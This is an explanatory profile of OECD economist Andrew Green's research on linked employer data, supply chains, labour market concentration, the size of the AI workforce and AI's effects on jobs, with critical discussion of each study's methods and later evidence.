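# Andrew Green: an OECD economist's career and his research on AI, skills and jobs

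## Who is Andrew Green, and what did he work on before AI?

Andrew Green is a labour economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body through which the governments of mostly rich countries compare their statistics and policies. By 2026 he was a senior economist leading its team on productivity, firm growth and employment, according to his OECD biography. He has a PhD in economics from Cornell University and worked at the US Census Bureau before joining the OECD. He did his AI studies earlier in his time at the OECD, while working on employment and skills. They include a 2023 count of the people who can build AI systems, work for the OECD's *Employment Outlook* that year, and papers from 2024 on the skills employers ask for.

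Green's subjects have changed more than his method. He usually takes large datasets collected for other purposes, such as payroll records, job advertisements or tax returns, and links or harmonises them to study work or firms.

### The team he leads

The team studies how productive firms are, how they start, grow and close, and how well supply chains withstand shocks. The records it needs are hard to get because national statistical offices must keep data on individual firms confidential. OECD economists therefore write one program, which researchers and statisticians in each country run on their own files. They check that the output doesn't identify any single firm, then send back results for groups of firms. The OECD calls three of the team's projects, MultiProd, DynEmp and LIFT, distributed microdata projects because they work this way.

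DynEmp tracks employment in firms of different ages, sizes and industries. The OECD has described its core database as covering 16 member countries, plus Brazil and Costa Rica, from 2001 to 2015. OECD researchers used it to study why business dynamism had declined. MultiProd tracks productivity and wages, and the version the OECD described around 2020 covered 22 countries from 1995 to 2012. Average productivity is a poor guide to policy because two countries can have the same low average for different reasons, one because it has too few excellent firms and the other because too many weak ones survive. Both descriptions are some years old, and version 2.1 of the MultiProd code came out in April 2024, according to the OECD's *MultiProd v2.1 README* (2024).

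The third project, LIFT (Leveraging Inter-Firm Transactions), concerns trade between firms. Firms pay value-added tax (VAT) at each stage of a supply chain, and some tax offices require them to report their transactions with each trading partner. Estonian firms registered for VAT must report transactions above €1,000 a month, and at least 15 countries now have similar data, according to the OECD's *What makes VAT data special for policy making?* (2025). OECD economists had already used the Estonian records to sort more than 100,000 firms into 13 main communities, and found that three quarters of all transactions were between firms in the same community. The OECD and DG GROW, the European Commission's department for industry, launched LIFT in early 2025 to expand the use of such records.

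Green published two papers in this field that year. In *The transmission of foreign shocks to the Estonian production network*, Green, Guillouet and Lalanne (2025) treated the early Covid-19 lockdowns in China as a shock that Estonian importers did not cause. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change among firms hit by the shock with the change among other firms over the same period. The importers' purchases from abroad and sales inside Estonia both fell by 6%. Firms that bought from the importers lost 5% of their sales, and firms that supplied them lost 7%. The importers' own domestic purchases fell by only 2%, but this figure need not match the suppliers' 7% loss because the percentages are averages over different sets of firms.

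Firms with larger inventories and more varied suppliers fared better. Green and his co-authors say only that these may have protected firms. That caution seems right, since firms that keep larger inventories may also be stronger in other ways.

The second paper, from September 2025, was the first output of the LIFT network itself. In *Understanding supply chains in OECD countries from VAT transaction data*, Green, Palmou and Tsoref (2025) compared Estonia with Croatia. The average firm has 8 business customers in the Estonian data and 42 in the Croatian data. The median firm has 2 suppliers in Estonia and 25 in Croatia. Some of this gap probably comes from the tax forms, because Croatia records transactions of any size while Estonia leaves out small ones, and the authors had not yet made the two countries' data comparable. They consider Estonia's threshold among the lowest, so they expect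 its data to include most of the real network. But they also accept that reporting rules explain part of any difference between countries, and they call their results a prototype.

It is not clear whether Green has formally changed directorate. The 2026 biography does not mention one. The Estonian lockdown paper appeared in the OECD's science, technology and industry series, and was his only paper there as of spring 2026, according to RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics. His RePEc profile still lists him in the Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs, where he wrote his AI studies, but the profile appears out of date because its newest paper is from 2023.

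### Linked records at the Census Bureau

At the Census Bureau, Green worked in the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD) programme, which links workers' records to those of the businesses that employ them. His biographies give no year for his doctorate or his time at the bureau, but his Census working papers begin in 2017.

*Total Error and Variability Measures for the Quarterly Workforce Indicators* (McKinney, Green and colleagues, 2020) explains how LEHD links workers to employers using state unemployment insurance records, which show what each employer paid each worker. LEHD counts a job wherever someone earned at least one dollar from a non-federal employer in a given quarter. The bureau then adds data from other sources about the worker, such as age, sex and education, and about the workplace, such as its address and industry, so economists can study workers and employers together.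 Statistical models fill in each missing item ten times, so researchers can see how much their results depend on the estimated values.

In *Hours Off the Clock*, Green (2017) asked how many hours people work beyond those their employers pay for. Payroll records show only paid hours and household surveys show only the hours people report working, so he linked the two and took the difference.

Green was partly interested in why output per hour sometimes rises when the economy weakens. One suggested reason is that employees who fear for their jobs work unpaid hours, which makes each paid hour look more productive. That would fit efficiency wage theory, in which the threat of losing a good job keeps people working hard. Green compared local labour markets and found that unpaid hours varied only a little with economic conditions. He took this as a sign of labour hoarding, where firms keep more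 staff in a slump than they have work for, and concluded that unpaid hours could not explain the changes in productivity.

He also found larger gaps between hours worked and hours paid in small firms, and in industries with many violations of wage and hour law. People don't report their own hours very accurately, so the pattern across firms is probably more reliable than the size of the gap. The pattern can still help labour inspectors decide where to look.

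His other Census Bureau work was more technical. With Mark Kutzbach and Lars Vilhuber, he compared commuting flows in survey and administrative data. In two papers with Kevin McKinney, Vilhuber and John Abowd, he measured the total error in the bureau's published job statistics. They found that figures covering at least ten jobs were very accurate, while those covering one or two were much less reliable.

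Andrew Green is a common name, but all these papers belong to one man. The 2020 paper on Census statistics lists its second author, Andrew S. Green, as an economist at the OECD, with an OECD e-mail address. RePEc's profile of the same Andrew S. Green includes the Census papers, the 2019 paper on middle-skill workers, the study of employers' power and the 2023 paper on the AI workforce. The 2025 supply-chain papers are missing from that profile, but they fit his OECD biography, which names LIFT among his team's projects and gives the same history at LEHD and Cornell.

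### Middle-skill workers and employers' power

Green was writing for the OECD by 4 June 2019, when the earliest OECD paper on his profile came out, though he may have joined well before then. According to an undated speaker's biography from ITAPA, a Slovak conference, he was on the OECD's Future of Work team, where he worked on job mobility, non-standard work and the prospects of low-wage workers. He also had a research interest in how platform work, franchising and outsourcing affect workers.

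The 2019 paper dealt with job polarisation, the decline of middle-skill jobs relative to high-skill and low-skill ones. Economists define middle-skill jobs here as occupations in the middle of the wage ranking, such as machine operators and office clerks. Quartz's *The middle skill job is disappearing in rich countries* reported from OECD figures that these jobs' share of employment across OECD countries fell from 49% in 1995 to under 40% in 2015, and that high-skill jobs replaced about 80% of the loss.

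In *What is happening to middle skill workers?* (2019), Green built a profile of the typical worker who used to hold a middle-skill job. He then looked at what workers who fit that profile do now, how likely they are to be working, and how stable and well paid their jobs are.

The OECD took up the same question, in much the same words, in a chapter of its 2020 *Employment Outlook*. An occupation can shrink because fewer young people enter it than older people retire from it, or because people leave it in mid-career. The OECD found that the first accounted for most of the decline in middle-skill occupations. The chapter's charts, listed under the OECD's *Employment shares of middle-skill occupations declined sharply*, show men and women without a university-level degree increasingly in low-skill occupations, with younger cohorts driving most of the change. People with a mid-level education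 were only slightly more likely than before to hold a high-skill job, so the growth in those jobs mostly went to other people. The chapter is the OECD's own work, so its results can't be credited to Green alone.

Polarisation also did not shrink the middle class as statisticians usually measure it. *Job polarisation and the middle class* (2019), a paper in the same OECD series as Green's, covers 18 countries and does not attribute any fall in the share of middle-income households to the loss of middle-skill jobs. The two results are compatible because a household's income depends on more than the skill level of one member's job.

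Green's 2019 paper and much of his research on AI are OECD working papers, which give their authors' views and do not represent the official views of the OECD or its member governments. According to the note at the front of *The Multiprod project*, a paper in the science and industry series, staff or outside consultants write working papers to share early insights and get comments. The *Employment Outlook* has more institutional weight because the OECD's Secretary-General takes responsibility for publishing it, but it does not necessarily represent member countries' official views either.

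By 2023 Green was in the Skills and Employability Division of the employment directorate, according to his author biography at ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy. In July of that year, he and four colleagues presented their work in ProMarket on monopsony, the power employers have over wages when they face few rivals for their workers. Such employers can pay less than they would have to in a competitive market. Competition authorities have long watched for firms that overcharge customers but, until recently, gave far less attention to firms that underpay staff.

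Green wrote *Labor Market Concentration and Competition Policy across the Atlantic* (2022) with Araki, Bassanini, Luca Marcolin and Cristina Volpin. The paper compares labour market concentration, the extent to which a few employers do most of the hiring, on the two sides of the Atlantic. They used a harmonised set of online job advertisements, which they describe as part of the largest cross-country study of labour market concentration to date. Concentration is usually measured by squaring each employer's share of the vacancies in a local market and adding up the squares. A single employer gives a score of 1, and ten equal employers give 0.1.

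Araki and colleagues found that European labour markets were no more competitive than North American ones, and that concentration had broadly similar effects in both places, even though European workers generally have stronger legal protections. The second finding matters because concentration only shows how many employers a worker can choose between, and strong unions or minimum wages could in principle stop a dominant employer from using its position. Araki and colleagues recommended a mix of competition enforcement, merger control and regulation.

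### Job advertisements, AI skills and AI exposure

Online job advertisements also became the main data source for Green's research on AI. The firm Lightcast collects them from the web and records the occupation, employer, place and skills listed in each one. This online vacancy data is available quickly and is very detailed. It shows what employers are asking for within an occupation, which official statistics rarely do.

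Its main bias is that it misses jobs that nobody advertises online. A restaurant may find a dishwasher through a card in the window, while a bank looking for a data analyst will almost certainly post the job on the web. High-skilled jobs are therefore over-represented. In a study of concentration, the missing employers could make some low-wage markets look more concentrated than they are. In a study of AI, the data will tend to overstate the share of hiring that involves technical specialists. Comparisons over time suffer less, provided that the share of hiring done online stays roughly steady in each occupation. Even with full coverage, the data would show what employers asked for, which may differ from what the people they hired had.

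In Green's studies, AI skills are the knowledge a person needs to develop or maintain AI systems, such as machine learning. Using an AI tool does not require them, so an engineer who trains a chatbot has AI skills but a lawyer who only drafts contracts with it does not.

AI exposure measures how far the abilities a job requires overlap with what AI can now do. Lawyers and engineers may both have highly exposed jobs. High exposure doesn't determine whether AI will replace workers or help them, because a law firm could use the same AI abilities to take on more clients with its present staff or to handle its present clients with fewer people. Most occupations are exposed to some degree, but few workers have AI skills, so there can be a shortage of AI specialists even while office jobs are under threat. Green's 2023 paper with Lucas Lamby on the AI workforce is about these specialists.

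## How many people build AI systems, and who are they?

Official statistics have no occupation called "AI worker". The international classification of occupations groups statisticians with actuaries, so someone who trains neural networks may share a category with someone who runs a pension fund. Counting all software developers would give too high a number, because most lack AI skills. Governments had begun to write national AI strategies without knowing how many AI specialists their countries had.

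In *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*, Green and Lamby (2023) try to count the people who build AI systems. They define the AI workforce as workers with skills in statistics, computer science and machine learning who could develop and maintain AI systems. This includes people who don't currently build AI, such as a statistician who knows machine learning but works on insurance tables, because a firm could hire her to do so.

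### From job advertisements to a headcount

Green and Lamby began with American online vacancy data and a fixed list of AI skills, such as machine learning, natural language processing and neural networks. If an advertisement named at least one skill on the list, they classed it as asking for AI skills. They then worked out what share of the advertisements in each occupation did so. Finally, they multiplied each share by the number of people working in that occupation, which they took from labour force surveys, and added up the results:

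AI workforce = sum over all occupations of (share of advertisements asking for AI skills × number of people employed)

Here is an example with invented numbers, for a country with one million workers.

| Occupation | People employed | Advertisements asking for AI skills | Estimated AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Engineers and technical managers | 80,000 | 1% | 800 |
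| Everyone else | 900,000 | 0.1% | 900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 2,700 (0.27%) |

The last step matters because technical jobs are over-represented in online job advertisements. Suppose employers in this country post 100,000 advertisements, of which 12,000 are for developers and 18,000 for engineers and managers. They would then ask for AI skills in 850 advertisements, or 0.85%, which is about three times the AI workforce's share of employment. Actual American figures for 2019 show a similar gap. Employers asked for AI skills in 0.78% of advertisements, but the AI workforce made up 0.37% of employment.

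Weighting by employment can't correct a bias within an occupation, though. Livestock farmers ranked among the ten occupations with the highest demand for AI skills, at least partly because few farm jobs are advertised online and those that are tend to be unusually technical.

The share also depends on the choice of list. Green and Lamby applied other researchers' rules to the same American advertisements and got shares from 0.40% to 1.38%. One earlier study instead selected whole occupations whose members could work on AI, and these accounted for 11.48% of advertisements.

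A bigger assumption is that the American shares hold everywhere. Green and Lamby applied them to all 24 countries because the skill list was in English and because nobody had checked how representative the advertisements were in some European countries. A country's figure therefore depends only on its mix of occupations, and the method can't detect whether, for example, Greek and Finnish software developers differ in how often they know machine learning.

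To check this assumption, they built a simple statistical classifier that does not need a list. They trained it on advertisements that mention machine learning to flag others with a similar mix of skills. It flagged 0.72% of advertisements in the United States, 0.53% in the United Kingdom, 0.44% in Germany and only 0.10% in Finland. Green and Lamby suspect that many relevant jobs are missing from the Finnish data. But the general pattern suggests that American shares are too high for other countries, so they call their estimates an upper bound.

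That seems right for the list they chose, but a looser definition of AI skills would give a higher number. The method also assumes that people already working in an occupation have AI skills as often as new advertisements ask for them. Green and Lamby acknowledge that no one had verified this. Growing firms post more advertisements, and employers sometimes ask for skills the job doesn't need, so this assumption probably makes the estimate too high as well.

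### How large the AI workforce was

On average across the 24 countries, 0.34% of workers had AI skills in 2019. In a country of 100 million people, that would be a little over 230,000 workers. The share was highest in the United Kingdom and northern Europe, at around 0.45%, and lowest in southern Europe, with Greece at about 0.2%.

The United States came tenth. ITIF, an American think tank on technology policy, took this as a sign that the country was falling behind, and called for better science education and more skilled immigration. The ranking can't support that conclusion, because it shows only that nine countries had a larger share of their workers in occupations that *American* employers associate with AI. By the classifier's figures, the share of job advertisements in which employers asked for AI skills was about a quarter lower in Britain than in the United States. If the same gap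 held within each occupation, the British estimate would fall to roughly the American level or below it.

The average share had been 0.07% in 2011, so it grew almost fivefold in eight years. (According to the paper's summary, the share almost tripled, which does not fit these figures, and the abstract puts the 2019 share at under 0.3%.) Almost all of the growth came from rising demand for AI skills within occupations, since the occupations that use these skills grew little as a share of employment. But the share within each occupation comes from American job advertisements in every year, so the growth recorded for Norway or Portugal mostly reflects rising demand from American employers.

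### Who has AI skills

Two thirds of the AI workforce had a university-level degree, compared with 38% of all workers. Women made up 35% of the AI workforce but 53% of all employed graduates, and they were a minority of the AI workforce in every country. In the AI workforce, 44% were under 40, compared with 45% of other graduates. In the European countries, almost half of the AI workforce was in the top fifth of earners.

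These figures describe occupations more than they describe AI specialists. Labour force surveys don't record who has AI skills, so Green and Lamby used the make-up of each occupation, giving more weight to those with more AI job advertisements. If 20% of a country's software developers are women, they assume that 20% of its developers with AI skills are women too. That may well be too high. A LinkedIn study of individual profiles, which Green and Lamby cite, found that women were less than 20% of AI workers in the United States.

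Later data on individuals shows a similar pattern. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the German think tank Interface, sorted the online profiles of AI professionals into three tiers. In the EU countries it covers, women were 36.7% of people who know about AI but do not work on it technically, 24.9% of software and data professionals, and 20.9% of AI researchers and engineers. Interface guessed each person's sex from their first name, which adds some error, but probably not enough to explain such large differences between the tiers.

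Green and Lamby consider the workforce's diversity as important as its size or skill. If a firm has mostly promoted men, a system trained on its records will probably recommend men, and they argue that a more varied team is more likely to notice the bias. The studies they cite for this are about women policymakers in India and the racial make-up of juries, so they are inferring that the same applies to software teams.

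They compared the AI workforce with graduates, not with all workers, because the comparison affects which remedy fits. If women were scarce in AI only because they were scarce among graduates, governments should widen access to university. But women are the majority of employed graduates, so the problem must arise in the choice of subject or later. Interface reports that women earn nearly 60% of all degrees in OECD countries but only 22% of bachelor's degrees in computing and related fields.

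### Training and shortages

Green and Lamby also found little sign that people pick up AI skills through courses later in life. About 16% of the AI workforce had taken part in training in the previous four weeks, compared with 18% of all employed graduates. Only a fifth of the AI workforce's training was in information technology. They add that this is not conclusive, since someone who learns machine learning from colleagues on a research team would not report it as training.

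They conclude from this that policy should favour training within firms over spending on general education. The evidence doesn't establish that, because low rates of training could mean that firms neglect it, but could equally mean that people already have AI skills when they leave university, which would be a reason to fund universities.

Finally, Green and Lamby asked whether countries had a shortage of AI specialists. Between 2017 and 2019, employment in the AI workforce grew by 63%, compared with 3% for all workers. Its average weekly hours rose slightly, while those of other workers fell. But its hourly wages grew by 7%, compared with 9% overall. Employers who can't find enough staff usually raise pay, so they suggest that the supply of specialists may have been keeping up with demand.

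This is the weakest of their findings. The 63% mostly reflects the rise in advertisements asking for AI skills, so it shows what employers wanted, not whom they hired. The wage figure, by contrast, is an average over whole occupations, so it would hardly have moved if pay had risen sharply for the one developer in twenty who knew machine learning and stayed flat for the other nineteen. Another reason for caution, which Green and Lamby mention, is that start-ups often pay AI specialists partly in shares.

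### Counts since 2019

The data ends three years before the release of ChatGPT, and a fixed list of skills will miss any that employers have started asking for since. The count also doesn't measure how widely firms use AI. A hospital that buys software to read scans may never advertise for machine learning skills, even if its staff use the software every day.

More recent estimates are higher, but they use broader or different definitions. The European Commission's *Shaping and strengthening European AI talent*, a report from November 2025, put AI talent at 0.41% of the EU workforce in 2023, more than double the 2016 level. That figure includes people who use AI skills in other fields. The OECD now puts workers with advanced AI expertise at around 1%, according to *Skills in the AI Age*, the Maltese government agency MDIA's summary of an OECD report from July 2026. The OECD report still lists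 Green and Lamby's paper among its references. The gap between 0.34% and 1% is therefore not evidence of growth, because the estimates don't measure the same group.

In the most detailed recent count, Interface found 1.6 million AI professionals in 84 countries in September 2025, using profiles collected by the data firm Revelio Labs. The United States and India had the most, but the data does not cover China properly. Euronews (2026) reported that the United Kingdom came third, with about 145,000. That is a little over 0.4% of the roughly 34 million people in work there, close to Green and Lamby's figure for 2019.

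The match is probably a coincidence, because Interface includes people in non-technical roles and leaves out anyone without a public profile. In Germany it counts nearly 25,000 people who know about AI but do not build it, more than 75,000 software and data professionals, and just over 17,000 AI researchers and engineers. So only about one in seven of Germany's AI professionals works directly on the deep learning methods behind current AI systems. A language model classified the profiles, and its classifications matched human judgement on 80 of 100 test profiles, so the totals are more reliable than the classification of any one person.

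### What AI skills pay

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by surveying workers directly. Pouliakas, Santangelo and Dupire (2025), in *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?*, used a 2021 survey of about 46,000 workers in 29 European countries. Respondents reported whether they had written any computer code in the past month and, if so, whether their programs used AI methods such as machine learning. The researchers argue that this is better than searching job advertisements for keywords, which reveals little about the jobs in which people use the skills.

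But the survey looks much less reliable as a headcount than Green and Lamby's estimate. It implies that 7.9% of workers with at least an upper secondary education were AI developers, yet the share was only 1.5% among those interviewed by telephone. Pouliakas and colleagues treat the higher figure as an upper bound, and think programmers may be more willing to answer surveys online. It seems at least as likely that some respondents misunderstood the question, since about one in seven of the supposed AI developers worked in sales, services or elementary occupations such as cleaning and labouring.

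The survey is more useful on pay because researchers can use it to compare programmers who use AI methods with those who don't. Among programmers of the same age, sex and education, those who used AI methods earned about 8% more per hour. The difference fell to about 4% after the researchers also accounted for industry, occupation, the skills the job required and performance-related pay. They prefer the higher estimate because getting into a more demanding job is one of the ways AI skills raise pay. AI developers earned between 12% and 24% more than similarly educated workers who did not program at all.

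If some of these respondents were not AI developers, the true premium could be larger. But part of the premium may not be due to AI skills, because people who learn machine learning may be stronger programmers anyway. The "gamble" in the title refers to how widely pay varies. About 72% of AI developers received bonuses, commissions or other performance pay, compared with 46% of other programmers.

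The premium was also larger for women (11%) than for men (4%). Pouliakas and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of women with AI skills. That explanation is incomplete, because a shortage of women would raise women's pay more than men's only if employers wanted to hire women specifically, not just people with the skills.

Green and Lamby's averages could not detect an AI premium among programmers. The premium casts some doubt on their suggestion that supply was keeping up with demand, but doesn't refute it, because a single survey can't show whether the premium was rising or falling. Demand has grown since then. American advertisements for AI jobs have roughly doubled since 2023 and typically offer $177,000, according to LinkedIn data reported in Allwork.Space's *Women Made Up Just 26% Of AI Hires In 2025, LinkedIn Finds* (2026). It is unclear how much of that salary is for AI skills,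 because many of these people would earn high pay in other technical jobs.

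## Has AI reduced employment or changed the quality of jobs?

In *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, the employment chapter of the OECD's *Employment Outlook*, Green (2023) found little evidence that AI had reduced employment. He subtitled the chapter "No signs of slowing labour demand (yet)". The "yet" matters because his evidence predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022.

### How automation can add or remove jobs

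Green gives the example of a warehouse where pickers walk to the shelves to collect the items in each order, and packers box them. If the firm installs an AI system that moves the shelves to the pickers, it needs fewer pickers, which is the displacement effect. Each order also costs less to handle, so the firm can cut its prices, win more business and hire more packers and forklift operators. This is the productivity effect. Someone also has to monitor and maintain the moving shelves, and the jobs created by these new tasks are the reinstatement effect.

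Theory can't give the net result because it depends on how much orders grow. Suppose the warehouse has 60 pickers and 40 other workers, and the new system halves the number of pickers needed per order. With the same number of orders, the firm would employ 70 people, plus perhaps five technicians to look after the shelves. Orders would have to grow by 36% to return employment to 100. If lower prices attracted only 20% more orders, the firm would employ 89 people.

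The outcome therefore depends on how much money AI saves, how much of the saving the firm passes on to customers, and how much more they buy as a result. Customers may also spend the money saved at other firms, which creates jobs there. The balance can change over time, because the first price cuts may bring in many new customers and later cuts hardly any.

AI can also make people better at all their existing tasks without taking any over. Green gives this effect less weight. Economists long treated it as the main way technology affects work, but that view implies that new technology almost never reduces demand for labour, which he considers unrealistic.

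### Measuring AI exposure

To test these ideas, economists need to know which jobs AI could affect. Green relies on an index of AI exposure by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. They started with nine applications of AI, such as image recognition, from a project by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that tracked AI's progress. They took a list of human abilities from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what jobs require. For each application, they asked 200 gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk whether it could be used for each ability, for example whether image recognition could be used for near vision.

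The version in Green's chapter combines these answers with AI's progress from 2010 to 2015:

exposure of an ability = sum over the nine applications of (share of respondents who linked the application to the ability × AI's progress in that application)

O*NET also rates how important each ability is in almost 1,000 occupations, so researchers can turn ability scores into occupation scores. AI had made the most progress in abilities such as ordering information, memorising and spotting patterns quickly, and the least in those that need physical strength. Managers, engineers and business professionals score highest because they depend heavily on the first kind, while cleaners and farm labourers score lowest.

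Chief executives are also among the most exposed, though Green expects firms will always need a human at the top for legal and ethical reasons.

The index has obvious weaknesses. It relies on gig workers, who are not experts on AI, and its progress scores stop in 2015. Green replies that firms take years to adopt new technology, so older advances are the right ones to compare with employment in the following years. He also points out that early measures of exposure to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, still rank well-paid, highly educated occupations near the top. But the effects could differ, because every occupation could have become much more exposed without changing the ranking, a possibility Green accepts.

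### The evidence up to 2023

In the broadest study Green considered, OECD economists Alexandre Georgieff and Raphaela Hyee adapted the index to 23 countries, using a survey in which adults report what they do at work. They then compared employment growth in more and less exposed occupations. Employment grew slightly faster in the more exposed occupations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Greater exposure was clearly linked to faster growth only in occupations where workers used computers most.

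Daron Acemoglu and co-authors used online job advertisements to look more closely at the United States. Firms more exposed to AI in 2010 later advertised fewer jobs that did not require AI skills. This was true even when they compared local labour markets within the same firm. They excluded industries that produce AI and vacancies that required AI skills, which removed most of the reinstatement effect from their figures. The fall in other vacancies therefore suggests that displacement outweighed any productivity effect.

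Yet Acemoglu and his co-authors found no significant effect of AI exposure on total employment, whether they compared industries within local areas up to 2017 or detailed occupations up to 2018. They think the cuts in hiring were too small to show up in the totals. Green adds that new jobs for people with AI skills may have offset the cuts, though he notes that nobody had tested this on all vacancies together. The first explanation seems stronger. Green and Lamby estimate that AI specialists made up only 0.37% of American employment in 2019, so hiring more of them could have offset only a small loss.

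Surveys of firms gave more positive results. The US Census Bureau asked more than 300,000 businesses about their use of advanced technology between 2016 and 2018. Among those that had adopted AI, 26% said AI had increased their employment and fewer than 10% said AI had reduced it. But these are shares of firms, not of jobs, and a firm that grows by taking customers from a rival may report a gain while the rival cuts staff. A British survey of 759 managers found more staff turnover after AI adoption but no clear net change in employment.

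Green also reports a study of equity analysts, who predict how shares will perform. Analysts were more likely to leave the profession if they covered companies with plenty of public data, which AI can process easily. This and the vacancy study were the only two he found that tried to separate AI's displacement effect from its productivity effect, and displacement was stronger in both. So the evidence in 2023 ruled out a large fall in total employment, but it gave little reason to think that AI was harmless to the workers whose tasks it took over.

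### Why the effect was small

Green's simplest explanation is that few firms used AI. The share was 3.2% in the American survey, and in EU countries it ranged from 2% in Latvia to 23% in Ireland. The firms that did use AI had not yet saved much money.

Firms that adopted AI tended to shrink by not replacing people who left. A Canadian maker of car parts bought AI software to cut metal moulds, became much more productive, and reduced its staff gradually through planned retirements. Firms may also keep workers in case the AI works less well than they hoped. Green considers attrition preferable to layoffs, because people who lose their jobs in mass layoffs often earn less for years. Attrition is better for existing staff, but it leaves fewer openings for people looking for a first job.

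Another reason is that exposed jobs often include tasks AI can't do. Green cites an OECD study by Lassébie and Quintini, who asked experts how easily AI, robots and other machines could replicate about 100 skills and abilities. High-skilled occupations came out as the least at risk of automation, even though they are the most exposed to AI. Occupations in the highest-risk group account for 27% of employment on average. That group is defined as the riskiest quarter of occupations, so its share of employment would probably be near a quarter however great the danger was, and the figure shouldn't be read as a forecast of job losses.

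He also mentions that AI may help employers and jobseekers find each other faster, and that firms often spend years reorganising before they benefit from a new technology.

### What Green recommends

Green's policy proposals aim to strengthen the productivity and reinstatement effects. One is to rebalance taxes on labour and capital so that firms automate only when it brings real savings. Many countries tax labour much more heavily than capital, and some subsidise investment in machines, so a firm may automate a task even though the machine is barely cheaper than the worker. The worker is displaced, but prices hardly fall, so there is little new demand to create other jobs.

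He wants competition authorities to make sure firms pass on savings as lower prices, which fits his earlier work on employers' power. He also favours training, low unemployment, and stronger bargaining power for workers so that they share in any savings firms keep. He thinks governments should encourage uses of AI that support workers. Schools, for example, could use AI to take over some of teachers' work, or to find out how each pupil learns, which might increase demand for specialised teachers.

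These ideas come mostly from economic theory, especially papers by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They are sensible, but Green doesn't estimate how many jobs any of them would save.

### Pay, pace of work and bias

AI can change jobs without eliminating them. Green examined these changes with Angelica Salvi del Pero and Annelore Verhagen in a companion chapter, the OECD's *Artificial intelligence, job quality and inclusiveness* (2023). They expected pay to rise for workers whose skills complement AI, but thought it could fall for workers left competing for a smaller set of tasks.

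Much of their evidence came from interviews at firms using AI and from surveys in early 2022 of over 5,000 workers and over 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. TUAC (2023), the committee that represents trade unions at the OECD, summarised the main results in its response to the *Outlook*. Wages had mostly stayed the same, and interviewees reported rises in only 15% of cases. But just over 40% of workers expected AI to reduce wages in their sector over the next ten years.

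About three quarters of workers who used AI said it had made them work faster. Among workers managed by AI, the share was 85% in finance but 76% in manufacturing, about the same as for other manufacturing workers. In manufacturing, 31% of workers managed by AI had less control over the order of their tasks, compared with 20% of all AI users, a clearer difference than the one in work pace.

The OECD economists thought AI could help people with disabilities at work, and that live translation could help those who don't speak the language well. But they also warned that a biased system can repeat the same discrimination in every decision. Workers may not know why they lost out, which makes the decision hard to challenge. In one case that did reach court, Deliveroo's algorithm in Italy allocated shifts by ranking riders on reliability, without allowing for absences due to sickness or a strike.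 The court found this to be indirect discrimination.

TUAC welcomed the OECD's support for collective bargaining but thought its tone too optimistic. It pointed out that the surveys reached only people who still had jobs at firms that had adopted AI, so they missed anyone who had lost or left a job because of AI. This is a fair criticism, and the OECD made a similar point about its results on workers' health.

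The unions also objected to how Green's main finding might be read. They argued that if firms do not replace people who retire, employment can stagnate or fall and there will be fewer openings, even without layoffs. Green had said that attrition implies lower employment or slower growth, but he put more weight on its advantages over layoffs.

### Employment since 2023

Low adoption is now a much weaker explanation for small effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. (The 3.2% in Green's chapter comes from a different kind of survey, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.) Still, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. One reason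 may be that the firms using AI don't use it much. The executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5%.

The OECD repeated its surveys in 2026, this time with over 8,000 employers and over 22,000 workers. Its summary of the results, *The employment impact of AI*, does not name Green. It covers 14 countries and reports no widespread displacement. The risk of displacement appears greater for early-career workers, low-skilled workers and people at large employers.

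The Russian newspaper Kommersant gives more of the figures in *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026). Over the previous year, 39% of employers using AI had increased their staff and 11% had reduced it, while 12% of other employers had made cuts. The similar rates of cuts are reassuring, but they don't show what would have happened at the firms using AI without it.

Among employers that did link cuts to AI, 47% said junior staff had suffered more than experienced staff. More of these firms had only paused hiring (38%) than had only laid people off (28%), and 31% had done both. This is close to Green's earlier description of AI reducing employment mainly through jobs that firms do not fill.

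### The dispute over young workers

The best-known evidence on young people comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was thus 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

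The gap came mostly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. It remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested two common alternative explanations by excluding technology firms and accounting for higher interest rates. But it shrank when they accounted for the education each occupation requires, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap was also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused it.

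Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, examined whether young people in Denmark lose out at firms that use AI. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as software development and customer support, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared users of AI chatbots with similar non-users before and after the chatbots arrived. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

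Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut young workers' jobs any more than other workplaces. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline, but it is not conclusive, because the records stop in December 2024 and some firms may have hired fewer juniors in anticipation of AI before adopting it themselves.

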